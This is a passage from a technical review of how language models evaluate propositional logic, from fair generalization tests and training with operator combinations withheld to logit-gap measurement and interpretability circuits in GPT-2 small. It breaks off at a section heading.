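Supplying the table also makes the test fair. A wrong answer is evidence against a model only if the model had enough information to work out the right one. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) defines this condition precisely for training data. The data must include every operator acting on every combination of inputs it can receive, including values that come from sub-expressions, because otherwise more than one operator fits the data.

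Their propositional example has eight sentences. In each, a truth value "implies" a second truth value, which either has "not" in front of it or an operator that leaves it unchanged. Four training sentences are enough:

- True implies unchanged False
- True implies not False
- False implies not True
- False implies unchanged True

The four sentences shown to the model cover all four pairs of inputs to "implies" and both inputs to "not" and to "unchanged". The remaining four sentences are therefore a fair test, although the model has never seen them. Half the sentences are enough because "implies" takes only truth values as input, so it makes no difference whether True comes from "not False" or "unchanged True".

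The condition guarantees success only for a simple learner that memorises each operator's table and receives the correct value of every sub-expression during training. Geiger and colleagues built a much larger test of this kind, on whether one sentence entails another, with three balanced labels. Four standard networks of the time scored between 47% and 54%, while two networks whose structure matched the logic scored 80% and 90%. All six failed when trained without the intermediate values. These networks are now obsolete, but the condition still applies whenever someone trains a model on some combinations and tests it on others. Nobody can fully check a pretrained model's training text, but familiar operators are almost certainly fair to test. Invented operators need their full table in the prompt.

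### Change what should not matter

The pairs so far mostly change the correct answer. A second kind of pair leaves it alone and changes only the wording. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, turned such pairs into a statistical test. They counted the pairs where a model got only the original right, $n_{12}$, and the pairs where it got only the reworded version right, $n_{21}$. If the wording makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal, and

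$$z = \frac{n_{21}-n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_{21}+n_{12}}}$$

should be close to zero. With 20 pairs of the first kind and 5 of the second, z is −3, which chance would rarely produce. Pairs where the model got both versions right or both wrong don't enter the formula.

Jiang and colleagues tested six hypotheses on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Many of the problems asked whether an event is more probable than the same event combined with another. The combination can never be more probable. The best-known version is about a woman named Linda, and every model's accuracy fell when the solved example in the prompt called her Bob instead. Replacing "all" and "some" with synonyms in 200 syllogisms lowered most models' scores, though not Llama 3 70B's. Adding the names of respected news outlets and universities had a significant effect in about half the tests.

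They concluded that the models relied mainly on such surface features instead of reasoning. The test supports only the weaker claim that wording affected accuracy, since a model can apply the right rule and still misread an unusual phrase. Under one of the six hypotheses, improvement from hints counted as evidence against reasoning, although hints also help people who can reason. Passing the test is also weak evidence of reasoning, because changing variable names doesn't affect a model that copies the last "True" or "False".

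Recent benchmarks use both kinds of control. *LogicSkills* (2026) writes every formula once in plain English and once in nonsense words, so "A human chased a donkey that chased it" becomes "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it". *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* describes shuffling both the facts and the answer options, and reversing statements at random. A theorem prover confirmed the labels of 1,000 sampled problems from every configuration. The nonsense words, shuffling and reversals remove cues from vocabulary and position, but they don't specifically target cues from counts.

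*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) groups each question with several logical rewordings. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across the whole group in only 60.3% of 350 cases. It stayed consistent when "not (A and B)" became "not A or not B". Much of the inconsistency came from replacing "if A then B" with "if not B then not A", where it was consistent 72.4% of the time.

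### Immediate answers and written reasoning

Any of these items can be given to a model that must answer at once or to one that may write out its steps, but asking for an immediate answer doesn't guarantee one. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 28 open-weight models to give only the final answer to BIG-Bench Hard questions. Of the replies, 32% were longer than 16 tokens, and 44% of a sample of these contained a step of reasoning.

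They compared this with a forced answer, in which they wrote the opening of the reply and let the model generate at most 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off, written reasoning appeared to add 8.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard when they only requested a direct answer and 16.2 points when they forced one.

GPT-4o shows the same problem on propositional items. Rao and colleagues told it to answer with only True or False. It gave one-token answers to chains of "and" and "or", but wrote more than 300 tokens for chains of three or more invented operators. Its scores of 99.5% on both kinds of operator at length five therefore reflect different ways of answering. Rao and colleagues describe the one-token answers as retrieval, but the model could have computed them internally without writing any steps.

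When GPT-4o answered briefly, it scored 36% on chains of two TARNs, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Always answering True would score 37.5% on average, so one possible explanation is that it gave the same answer every time. In a smaller repeat, asking it to show its work raised its score from 33% to 100%.

*Hob-VL* (2026) removes written truth values by asking Boolean questions about images. With thinking disabled or kept to a minimum, every model scored between 48.5% and 50.6%, and always giving the same answer would score 50%. Thinking helped GLM on questions written in symbols but hardly at all on questions written in sentences. Misreading the images could also produce these scores, so they can't be attributed to the operator alone.

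| Test | Model | Little or no written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two TARN operators (Rao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 33% | 100% |
| Consistency across rewordings (*Controlled Reformulation Testing*) | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3% | 85.4% |
| Consistency across rewordings (*Controlled Reformulation Testing*) | GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Image questions in symbols (*Hob-VL*) | GLM | 48.6% | 63.5% |
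| Image questions in sentences (*Hob-VL*) | GLM | 50.4% | 51.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on chains of seven operators. In every one, its written steps correctly arrived at True, but it gave False as the final answer. Grading only the final answer would count these as failures of logic.

Older results on long formulas understate what current models can do. In 2025 Malek and colleagues asked models which of four sets of truth values made a formula true, so guessing would score 25%. With up to 16 variables, o1's accuracy fell from 100% at a nesting depth of 4 to 73% at depth 8 and 35% at depth 12. Without its thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 98% to 27% at depth 8. The models tried to eliminate options quickly, which worked only on small formulas.

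By 2026, some models could solve deeper problems. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* includes a harder task in which models search for a proof of one of four statements. GPT-4o scored close to chance by depth 8, but Qwen3.5-397B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, still scored above chance at depth 32, the deepest level tested. GPT-5 had already solved every problem in the extended SimpleLogic set.

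Immediate answers have improved less clearly. Only 9 of the 29 models in the probability benchmark had a competence floor above 0.5 when they answered directly or with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.570 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.455. The benchmark's questions involve words like "probably" and confusing negations, so the scores don't measure how well models handle "and" and "or".

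Comparable figures are harder to get for the newest models. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning turned off. With an open-weight model, an investigator can still write the start of the answer and read the logits of True and False at the next token.

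## Training with some operator combinations left out

Conflict items test a finished model. Anyone training a model can also choose which combinations of operators appear in the training data. For example, the data might include "not" and "or", but never "not" applied to an "or". A model that has learned the two operators separately should still handle "not (A or B)", while a model that has learned a separate rule for each familiar pattern should fail.

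### A task with seven gaps

*Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) reports this test on small networks. The network reads a formula and writes truth values for its letters that make the formula true, which is the reverse of evaluation. For "not a and (b or c)", one correct answer is "a false, b true". The network may omit c because its value then makes no difference.

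The formulas have 5 to 35 symbols, at most five letters, and five operators: "and", "or", "not", xor and "if and only if", which is true when both sides have the same value. Any answer that makes the formula true counts as correct, so guessing is fairly effective, since on average half of all complete assignments satisfy a formula.

The dataset, taken from earlier work, contained a shortcut. The right side of an operator was about twice as long as the left, averaging 5.5 tokens against 2.7. Mirroring a formula doesn't change its value, because these operators give the same result when their two sides are swapped. Yet a transformer trained on this data scored 94.5% on ordinary formulas and 56.6% on mirrored ones. Langedijk and colleagues swapped the sides of a random half of the sub-expressions, and a model trained on the result scored about 94.5% on both. On a set of longer formulas in which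 the right side was still longer, the new model scored 67.9% and the old one 73.7%, probably because the old model had been benefiting from the imbalance.

They then compared four designs for the part of the network that reads the formula. Two are transformers, one labeling each symbol with its place in the sequence and the other with its place in the formula's tree. A graph network passes information only between operators and their operands. An LSTM, an older design, reads the symbols one at a time.

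| Design | Ordinary test formulas | Longer formulas than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, sequence positions | 94.1% | 66.2% |
| Transformer, tree positions | 91.0% | 77.4% |
| Graph network | 87.0% | 72.3% |
| LSTM | 89.7% | 74.7% |

For the main test, they trained new versions of each network, each time leaving out one of seven patterns:

- "not" applied to an "and"
- "not" applied to an "or"
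- "not" applied to an xor
- "not" applied to the letter b
- "and" with a negated left side
- "and" with an xor as one operand
- "if and only if" with a negated operand

Where possible, the researchers rewrote formulas instead of deleting them. "Not (A or B)" became "not A and not B", which has the same truth table. The withheld formulas were therefore no harder to satisfy than the training formulas.

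### Negation was the exception

The transformers lost little or nothing on the last four patterns. A transformer that had never seen "not b" treated it like "not a", so it had learned something general about letters. The graph network did worse on an xor inside an "and", scoring 76%.

Leaving out "not" applied to an "and", an "or" or an xor hurt accuracy much more. Accuracy dropped sharply on formulas with the missing pattern and stayed the same on all others. Some of the errors were on very short formulas. For "not (a xor b)", both transformers answered that a is true and b is false. For "not (e and b)", the transformer with sequence positions answered that both letters are true. These answers would be correct without the "not".

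Langedijk and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting the "not" and seeing whether the answer changed. The transformer with sequence positions ignored the negation most often, and the graph network and LSTM least often. The transformer with tree positions could solve "not (e and b)", and the graph network and LSTM could solve both that and "not (a xor b)". None of the four designs could solve "not (a or b)".

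They conclude that transformers learn a separate negation for each operator. The results fit that conclusion, but negation may have been unusually hard because the task was to satisfy expressions rather than evaluate them. To satisfy "not (a or b)", a network must be able to make an "or" false. Elsewhere, making the "or" true is usually enough, so removing this pattern also removes much of the practice at making one false. A network that evaluates expressions gets that practice regularly, because "False or False" is an ordinary item. The study is therefore strong evidence that a score of 94% can hide a missing combination, but weaker evidence about how a transformer would evaluate "not (True or False)".

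### Recovering a missing truth-table row

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, withheld one row of an operator's truth table, which is more basic than a combination of operators. The task uses a line of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell's new value is the xor of its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three inputs give the truth table eight rows, and training never graded the model's output for one of them.

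Similarity to known rows does not help with xor. "True xor False xor True" is False, but changing any one of the three inputs makes the result True. A method that answers from the most similar rows will therefore always be wrong. Gray proves this for several standard methods.

The missing row can still be inferred from the data, because a wrong value at one step causes errors at the next, where the output is graded during training. A solver confirmed that two steps are enough to determine the missing value, but one is not. With 50 passes through the training data, a two-layer transformer recovered the row in 8 of 80 runs. On the rows that had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs with 220 passes.

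Gray's second experiment is closer to the formula experiment. The model gets a few whole numbers, works out which two operators connect them, and applies the same operators to a new number. Seven operators make 49 ordered pairs, and each training run left one out. On the four withheld pairs that Gray analysed in detail, average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, while the best simple baseline reached 18%. When the model no longer wrote out the intermediate steps, its accuracy fell to between 6% and 33%. Geiger and colleagues' networks had also failed without intermediate values. The formula networks never received any, which may be part of the reason they failed.

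These results show that transformers can do more than rely on similarity to their training examples. As Gray says, they don't show that any particular language model does.

### Longer and deeper expressions

Training can also leave out long or deeply nested expressions, which are then used for testing. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* examines length and depth separately. It trains a small GPT-2-style model on expressions with at most five operators and tests it on expressions with up to 14. On the longer expressions, the model scored between 66% and 86% with four levels of nesting, with no steady decline as length increased, but close to 50% at every length with seven levels.

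Too few layers can't be the whole explanation, because versions with four and eight layers never differed by more than one percentage point. Splitting the work between two networks helped. One located sub-expressions that were ready to evaluate, the other replaced them with their values, and the process repeated. At depth 12 this scored 66.7%, compared with 51.8% for a single network answering directly.

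Models can avoid this collapse. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained models on expressions with nesting depths of 1 to 8. On deeper expressions, an ordinary transformer averaged 97%, and a model that applies one layer repeatedly and has about a sixth as many parameters averaged 95%. The two studies used different notation and model sizes, but the range of training depths may also explain much of the gap between their results. A failure beyond the training range therefore reflects the particular training set as well as transformers.

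Chen also found a shortcut in the task of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The model could move information only one link per pass, so after a single pass it couldn't determine whether a 12-link path existed, and its accuracy should have been 50%. Models graded on their answer after every pass scored 65% to 69%, so they must have been using statistical cues. A model graded only on its final answer scored exactly 50%. With enough passes, it solved 84% of 10-link problems, where the others stayed at chance.

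The most complete success comes from *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, whose hand-built network appeared earlier. The same design can also learn its weights from examples. It has 280 parameters and applies a single layer over and over. On "((True or False) and (not False))", it works as follows:

1. It counts brackets from both ends, adding one for each bracket that opens and subtracting one for each that closes. The highest counts mark the innermost sub-expressions, here "(True or False)" and "(not False)".
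2. Within each of these, attention adds up the tokens at the operator's position. The first sum contains one "or", one True and one False.
3. A small feedforward block looks up the value for that combination. Both sub-expressions come out True.
4. The network writes each value in place of its sub-expression and leaves everything else alone, so the next pass starts from "(True and True)".
5. It stops when no brackets remain.

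Nine of ten training runs on depths 1 and 2 found an exact solution. The trained networks got every problem right at depths 3 to 30, with 100 problems per depth and expressions of up to 7,441 tokens. Standard transformers that also reuse one layer scored at least 98% at depth 2 after the same training, but only 50% to 61% at depth 3.

However, the network's designers built in much of the algorithm, including ways to count nesting and restrict attention to one sub-expression, and a rule for when to stop. The network learned which symbols to count and the value of each combination. It needs brackets around every operation and accepts at most three operands per operator. The result shows that very shallow examples can be enough to train a network whose structure matches the problem, but the comparison suggests that they aren't enough for an ordinary network.

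### When counting truth words is correct

The second step of that algorithm counts truth words. For a flat chain, in which one operator joins all the operands, the numbers of True and False operands are enough to determine the answer, whereas the counting described earlier was a shortcut that chose the majority value.

| Flat chain of | True exactly when |
|---|---|
| "and" | no operand is False |
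| "or" | at least one operand is True |
| xor | the number of True operands is odd |

"True and True and False" has two Trues and one False. The majority rule gives True for this count, while the rule for "and" gives False. Both rules use the count, but only the second uses it as the operator requires. A model that counts and then applies the right rule for each operator is evaluating the operators, so evidence that a model counts truth words does not by itself show that it uses a shortcut.

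Counting fails when the order of the operands matters. "True implies False" and "False implies True" contain the same words but have different values, so the 280-parameter network's sums couldn't distinguish them. Counting also fails across levels of nesting. "(True or False) and False" is False and "True or (False and False)" is True, but both have the same truth words in the same order, the same operators and the same number of brackets. Any rule that uses only counts, or that copies a truth word from a fixed position, gives the same result for both, so the pair is a useful addition to a test set. A network can still count within each innermost sub-expression, as the small network does, but it has to find the sub-expressions first.

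Evaluating a chain of xors requires an exact count, while evaluating a chain of "and"s only requires checking whether there are any Falses. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers (2026)* describes parity, the function that a chain of xors computes, as in a sense the most sensitive Boolean function, because changing any one input always changes the answer. In a chain of ten truth words joined by "and", changing a given word changes the answer only if the other nine are all True, which happens in one of 512 combinations. A model that overlooks one word will rarely give a wrong answer on random "and" chains of that length, but it will be wrong half the time on random xor chains.

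### What one attention layer can compute

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) make the difference between "and" and xor mathematically precise in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*. An attention block contains several heads, each of which takes its own weighted average over the tokens. The paper examines how many heads a single layer needs to compute a Boolean function without a feedforward block. The input is a row of truth values followed by a question token, where the model produces its answer.

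One attention head can compute a flat "and" of any length. It gives the question token a small weight, each True a far smaller one, and each False a large one. Nearly all the attention stays on the question token if every operand is True, but moves to the False tokens if there are any, so the attention on the question token gives the answer. The same arrangement works for "or" if True and False are swapped.

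Xor of k operands needs exactly k heads. The proof starts from the difference between the logits of the two answers, which for k heads has the form

$$\Delta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{s_j(x)}{d_j(x)}$$

Here $d_j$ is head j's total attention weight before normalisation, which is always positive, and $s_j$ is a weighted sum of what the head reads. Both are sums of terms that each depend on at most one operand.

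With one head and two operands, the sign of Δ is the sign of $s$. Since $s$ is a constant plus one term for each operand,

$$s(\text{T},\text{T})+s(\text{F},\text{F})=s(\text{T},\text{F})+s(\text{F},\text{T})$$

For xor, both values on the left must favour the answer False and both on the right must favour True. The two sides would then have opposite signs, so they can't be equal, which means one head can't compute xor.

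The general case works the same way. Multiplying Δ by all the denominators leaves its sign unchanged and turns it into a sum of products with k factors each. Every product depends on at most k operands, so with k + 1 operands it misses at least one. Flipping the missing operand leaves the product unchanged but reverses the correct xor answer. The products therefore sum to zero over all inputs when they are added where xor is False and subtracted where it is True. A model that got every input right would have a positive total, so the model must get at least one wrong. This holds for any vector size and arithmetic precision, so increasing either doesn't help.

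In the matching construction with k heads, each head's output depends only on the number of True operands, and the heads' combined output changes sign each time that number rises by one.

Computing an arbitrary function of $n$ truth values takes at most $2^n$ heads, and almost all functions need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. A single layer can't reuse intermediate results, which nested expressions require.

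These limits apply to a very restricted model. Rajaraman and colleagues also build the function into the weights, whereas a language model has to read the operator from the prompt. More layers help, since an explicit two-layer construction for parity exists, and so do feedforward blocks. Rajaraman and colleagues mention earlier transformers that learned parity-like tasks by collecting counts with attention and then processing them in a feedforward block. They call this a counting-style shortcut, using "shortcut" to mean a quicker way to carry out the computation, not a rule that ignores the operator.

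### Models whose training data nobody controls

A pretrained language model has almost certainly read "not (A or B)" in programs, textbooks and forum posts. Its success on that pattern therefore doesn't show that it could combine "not" and "or" without having seen them together, and a lack of such examples can't explain its failure. Training a large model seven times, leaving out different combinations each time, would be far too expensive.

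Langedijk and colleagues suggest finding the small network whose internal workings most resemble a large model's on the same task, then using the small network's failures to predict the large model's. They haven't tried this, and it requires a reliable way to compare the internals of very different networks.

Withholding examples during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, takes less compute than training a model from scratch. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to label propositional statements as true or false. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. Some models wrote out a proof first, while others answered immediately.

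Writing proofs generally improved accuracy on varied collections of statements. But on a narrow family with very long proofs, based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share), it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by as much as 50 percentage points. Many of the proofs written for this family never reached an answer. Models also sometimes gave the correct label after an invalid proof. The proportion of true statements could differ greatly between short and long proofs, so Tong and colleagues calculated the chance level separately for each collection, and it was sometimes well below 50%.

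Such a test controls only the last stage of training. If a fine-tuned model fails on longer proofs, fine-tuning didn't teach it a method that extends to them. If it succeeds, it may have learned the method during either fine-tuning or pretraining.

The mathematical results are even weaker evidence of what a particular model does. The limit on xor applies to one layer without a feedforward block. Language models have many layers with both attention and feedforward blocks, so the limit doesn't prevent them from evaluating a short expression. But a model that has the capacity to do this may not learn to do it in training, as the SimpleLogic experiments showed with BERT.

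When a model is already trained, the closest substitute for withholding a combination is to invent an operator. If a prompt defines TARN with a truth table, "not (A TARN B)" can't have appeared in the training text under that name. But TARN has the same table as "neither A nor B", so a model that recognises the table could use a familiar pattern. A fairer comparison would use several invented operators with different tables and test each one alone and under "not". If the model handles every operator alone but fails once "not" is added, the difficulty is in combining the operator with "not".

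## Measuring the logit gap, with GPT-2 as the example

Marking an answer right or wrong gives one bit of information per item. With access to a model's logits, an investigator can also measure how strongly it preferred one truth word to the other. For this, the logit gap is always the correct word's logit minus the incorrect word's:

$$g = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{incorrect}}$$

In the softmax formula, both words have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio of their probabilities:

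$$\frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{incorrect})} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{correct}}}}{e^{z_{\text{incorrect}}}} = e^{g}$$

The exponential of the gap is therefore the odds of the correct word over the incorrect one. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. A negative gap means the model gives the incorrect word a higher probability than the correct one.

Taking logarithms shows that the gap also equals the difference between the two words' log-probabilities, as *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out. Unlike the log-probability of the correct word alone, the gap stays informative when a model is nearly certain. Raising the correct word's probability from 99% to 99.9999% increases its log-probability by only 0.01, but increases the gap from 4.6 to 13.8 if the incorrect word has all the remaining probability.

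Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit gap for studying a model's parts. Each part adds its output to the residual stream, so it contributes a roughly fixed amount to the gap. Its effect on probability depends on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They also warn that the gap can grow just because the wrong word's logit fell, so it is worth looking at both logits.

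### Choosing the position and the prompt format

The logits should come from the position where the model is about to write the truth word. For a prompt ending in "is" or "Answer:", that is normally the last token, but chat-tuned models may write something else first. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for random numbers and computed the probability of each possible answer. Under its default chat template, Qwen3-0.6B gave a probability of 0.99965 to a marker that opens a block of reasoning. All the valid numbers together had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so comparing any two of them there would have been meaningless.

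Ansari closed the reasoning block and, in some conditions, also began the reply with "Answer: " so that the number would come next. This usually worked, but with Mistral-7B-Instruct the valid answers still had less than 0.01% of the probability.

A chat template wraps a prompt in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) prompted four chat-tuned models without a chat template, asking whether factual statements were true or false, and read the logits right after "Answer:". *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying the template lowered accuracy on math questions for all six models tested. Omitting the template makes the answer position easier to control, but the result may not describe how the model behaves in ordinary chat.

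### Choosing and combining spellings

Reading the logits for the wrong spelling of an answer can change a result even when the model stays the same. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images, whether particular objects appeared in pictures. One scoring rule compared the logits of lowercase "yes" and "no" without a leading space, but across 9,000 questions the model always wrote "Yes" or "No" with a capital letter and a leading space.

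On the hardest third of the questions, the rule turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers into "yes". The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 0.8221 to 0.7608. A list of eight spellings fixed the problem for this model, but the list used LLaVA's token IDs and gave an F1 of zero for two models with different vocabularies. An investigator therefore has to look up the spellings in each model's vocabulary.

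A space at the end of the prompt also matters because it changes the natural next token. After "Answer:", that token is a word with a leading space, but if the prompt already ends in a space, it is the word alone. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that where the space went shifted accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 11% and changed which model ranked first. Accuracy was generally higher when the space was part of the answer token, so it is safer to end the prompt without a space.

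With several spellings per word, an investigator also has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the correct answer is True, the logits of "True" and "true" are 12 and 8, and those of "False" and "false" are both 11.6. Three common rules then give different gaps:

| Rule | Score for true | Score for false | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the largest logit | 12.00 | 11.60 | +0.40 |
| Add the probabilities | 12.02 | 12.29 | −0.27 |
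| Average the logits | 10.00 | 11.60 | −1.60 |

For the second rule, the score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, $\log\sum_s e^{z_s}$.

Jayakumar and Thilak take the largest logit among each answer's spellings, because a model that always writes its most probable token would write that spelling. *RBCorr*, *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) and *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) add the spellings' probabilities instead. With this method, the exponential of the gap is still the odds of writing one answer over the other, in any listed spelling.

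Ahmad and colleagues average the logits of up to five spellings per word, dropping any spelling that a model's vocabulary splits into several tokens. Averaging keeps gaps on a similar scale when different numbers of spellings remain, and the gap is still a sum of contributions from the model's parts. But a spelling that the model would never write counts as much as the most likely one, and the exponential of the gap no longer gives the odds of the two answers. The first two rules are better for determining which answer a model gives.

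### Measuring a constant preference

Some models favor one answer word whatever the question. An older correction measures this preference on a content-free prompt, such as one with "N/A" in place of the question, and subtracts it. *RBCorr* compares this method with averaging the preference over 100 real questions, balanced so that each answer is correct equally often. On yes-no questions about short stories, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0% without correction, 70.8% with the content-free prompt and 87.9% with the balanced questions. On multiple-choice questions, correcting with the content-free prompt lowered its accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points.

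A correction also has to be measured separately for each prompt format and model. When *RBCorr* applied a correction from one prompt format to another, the correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten. The same was true when a correction from one model was applied to another.

Propositional tasks have a further difficulty because the truth words are the content. The prompt "N/A and N/A is" still contains "and", which may bias the model towards False. This bias is one of the shortcuts under investigation, so subtracting it would hide the effect being tested. A balanced set of real items avoids this problem.

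Suppose a model's logits favor the correct answer by $e$ on average, apart from a constant bias $b$ toward True. The average gap is then $e+b$ on items whose answer is True and $e-b$ on items whose answer is False. Averaging the two gives $e$, and half their difference gives $b$.

Ahmad and colleagues added the logit gaps for each true statement and its false counterpart, which cancels a constant preference in the same way. The average sum ranged from 7.78 for Llama-3-8B to 18.76 for Qwen2.5-7B, or about 3.9 to 9.4 per statement. They kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, so every gap was positive and the averages don't show how accurate the models were.

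### How far both truth words lead the vocabulary

The gap compares the logits of True and False only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much probability the two words have together. If their logits are 8 and 9 and the rest of the vocabulary has the combined weight of a single token with a logit of 12, the two words have about 6% of the probability. Raising both logits by 5 increases their share to 91% but leaves the gap at 1.

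Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that listing the possible answers in the prompt greatly increased their total probability. Accuracy didn't always improve, and it fell substantially for two older models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. The truth words in a propositional prompt may similarly make both True and False more likely without helping the model choose between them.

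*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports the logit gap for GPT-2 small on a task about names. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The mean logit gap between the two names was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. But the correct name's average probability was only 49%, which means much of the remaining probability was on words other than the two names.

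The total is a useful check on the spelling list. Wiegreffe and colleagues show that missing spellings can't change the preferred answer if the probability outside the list is smaller than the difference between the two answers' probabilities. With 55% on True and 35% on False, the remaining 10% couldn't put False ahead even if all of it belonged to unlisted spellings of "false".

### True and false in GPT-2 small

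In *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, Saraipour and Zhang (2025) measured the logit gap between "true" and "false" in the same model, GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small was released in 2019 and has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They call their prompts syllogisms, but in propositional terms "matches" returns its operand unchanged and "opposites" acts as "not". They filled templates with random letters and truth values and averaged the gap over 500 prompts of each type.

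| Type | Example | Correct answer | Mean gap | Implied odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is" | true | 1.8575 | 6.4 to 1 |
| Opposite | "Statement D and statement K are opposites. Statement D is true. Statement K is" | false | 1.2123 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Complex | The simple prompt with "Statement C is false" added before the last sentence | true | 1.3105 | 3.7 to 1 |

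The implied odds are the exponential of the mean gap, which differs from the average of the odds on each prompt. Two prompts with gaps of 0 and 4 have odds of 1 and 55, which average 28, but their mean gap of 2 implies odds of only 7.4.

Every simple prompt contains a single truth word, which is always the correct answer. Saraipour and Zhang describe the solution as finding this word and outputting it. The shortcut "copy the only truth word" therefore gives the same answer as logical reasoning on all 500 prompts.

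To find the parts of the model responsible, Saraipour and Zhang replaced each part's output with its output on altered prompts and measured the change in the gap. Five attention heads mattered most, numbered 7.2, 9.1, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.4 by layer and position within the layer. They named these Truth Heads because the heads attend to the truth word and raise its logit. The feedforward blocks had little effect.

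A small circuit (a selected set of the model's parts) containing only the Truth Heads had a mean logit gap of 1.9286, slightly more than the full model's 1.8575. The paper is inconsistent about the circuit's size, since its abstract attributes over 90% of the full model's performance to five heads and its introduction attributes 90% to three. Even with similar mean gaps, the circuit and the full model could still give different answers on individual prompts.

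Saraipour and Zhang conclude that GPT-2 has a "logical understanding of equivalence", partly because some of these heads give a high attention score to the pair "S" and "matches", where S is a statement's letter. But a model could ignore the sentence containing "matches" and still answer every simple prompt correctly, so copying is enough to explain the results on this task.

The complex prompts add a second truth word. The template always states A's value before C's, so copying the first truth word gives the right answer even when the two differ, while copying the last gives the wrong one. Some heads in layer 5 attend from the final mention of a statement to an earlier one, which could help the model look up the relevant fact. Putting the irrelevant statement first in half the prompts would help distinguish such a lookup from copying by position.

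### Producing a word that is not in the prompt

The opposite prompts are a better test because the correct answer never appears in them. A model that copied as strongly on these as on the simple prompts would have a mean gap of about −1.86, but GPT-2's was +1.21. Copying the only truth word therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Saraipour and Zhang propose a two-step mechanism. Several "negative" heads, including 7.3, 9.7 and 10.7, first attend to the truth word in the prompt and lower its logit. Feedforward blocks then raise the logit of the opposite word. According to the paper's main text, a circuit of five heads and four feedforward blocks recovers about 85% of the full model's performance.

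The evidence for the second step is mixed. Removing the feedforward blocks significantly reduced the gap, so they contribute to it. To show how, Saraipour and Zhang list the tokens that score highest in the model's internal state before and after the feedforward block in layer 10. After the block, "true" and "false" are both at the top, with "true" listed first. This shows that both words increased their lead over the rest of the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the block turned one word into its opposite.

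Head 10.7 also has a simpler explanation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression* (2023) and found that it mainly prevents repetition. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". This behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect.

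If head 10.7 lowers the logit of whichever truth word appears in the prompt, it would help on opposite prompts and hurt on simple ones. Consistent with this, Saraipour and Zhang found that removing the head improved performance on the simple task. A head that works this way doesn't need to represent negation. The feedforward blocks could then raise the logits of both truth words, leaving the absent one ahead.

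This still doesn't explain why GPT-2 favors the truth word in the prompt after "matches" and the other after "opposites". Saraipour and Zhang found that earlier heads had no significant influence on where the negative heads attend, so they don't identify how the word "opposites" affects the answer. Sentence order may also affect it, because their opposite prompts give the relation before the truth value, while their simple prompts give it afterwards. A minimal pair would keep the order and change only the relation, from "B matches A" to "B is the opposite of A".

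*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) also studies GPT-2 small, but attributes negation mainly to heads in layers 4 to 6. Removing them made the model less sensitive to negation on the study's own prompts, but slightly more sensitive on a second dataset. Saraipour and Zhang used different prompts, so the two studies' results don't contradict each other, but the results are a reason not to treat the later heads as GPT-2's general mechanism for "not".

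### How a positive mean can hide a failing half

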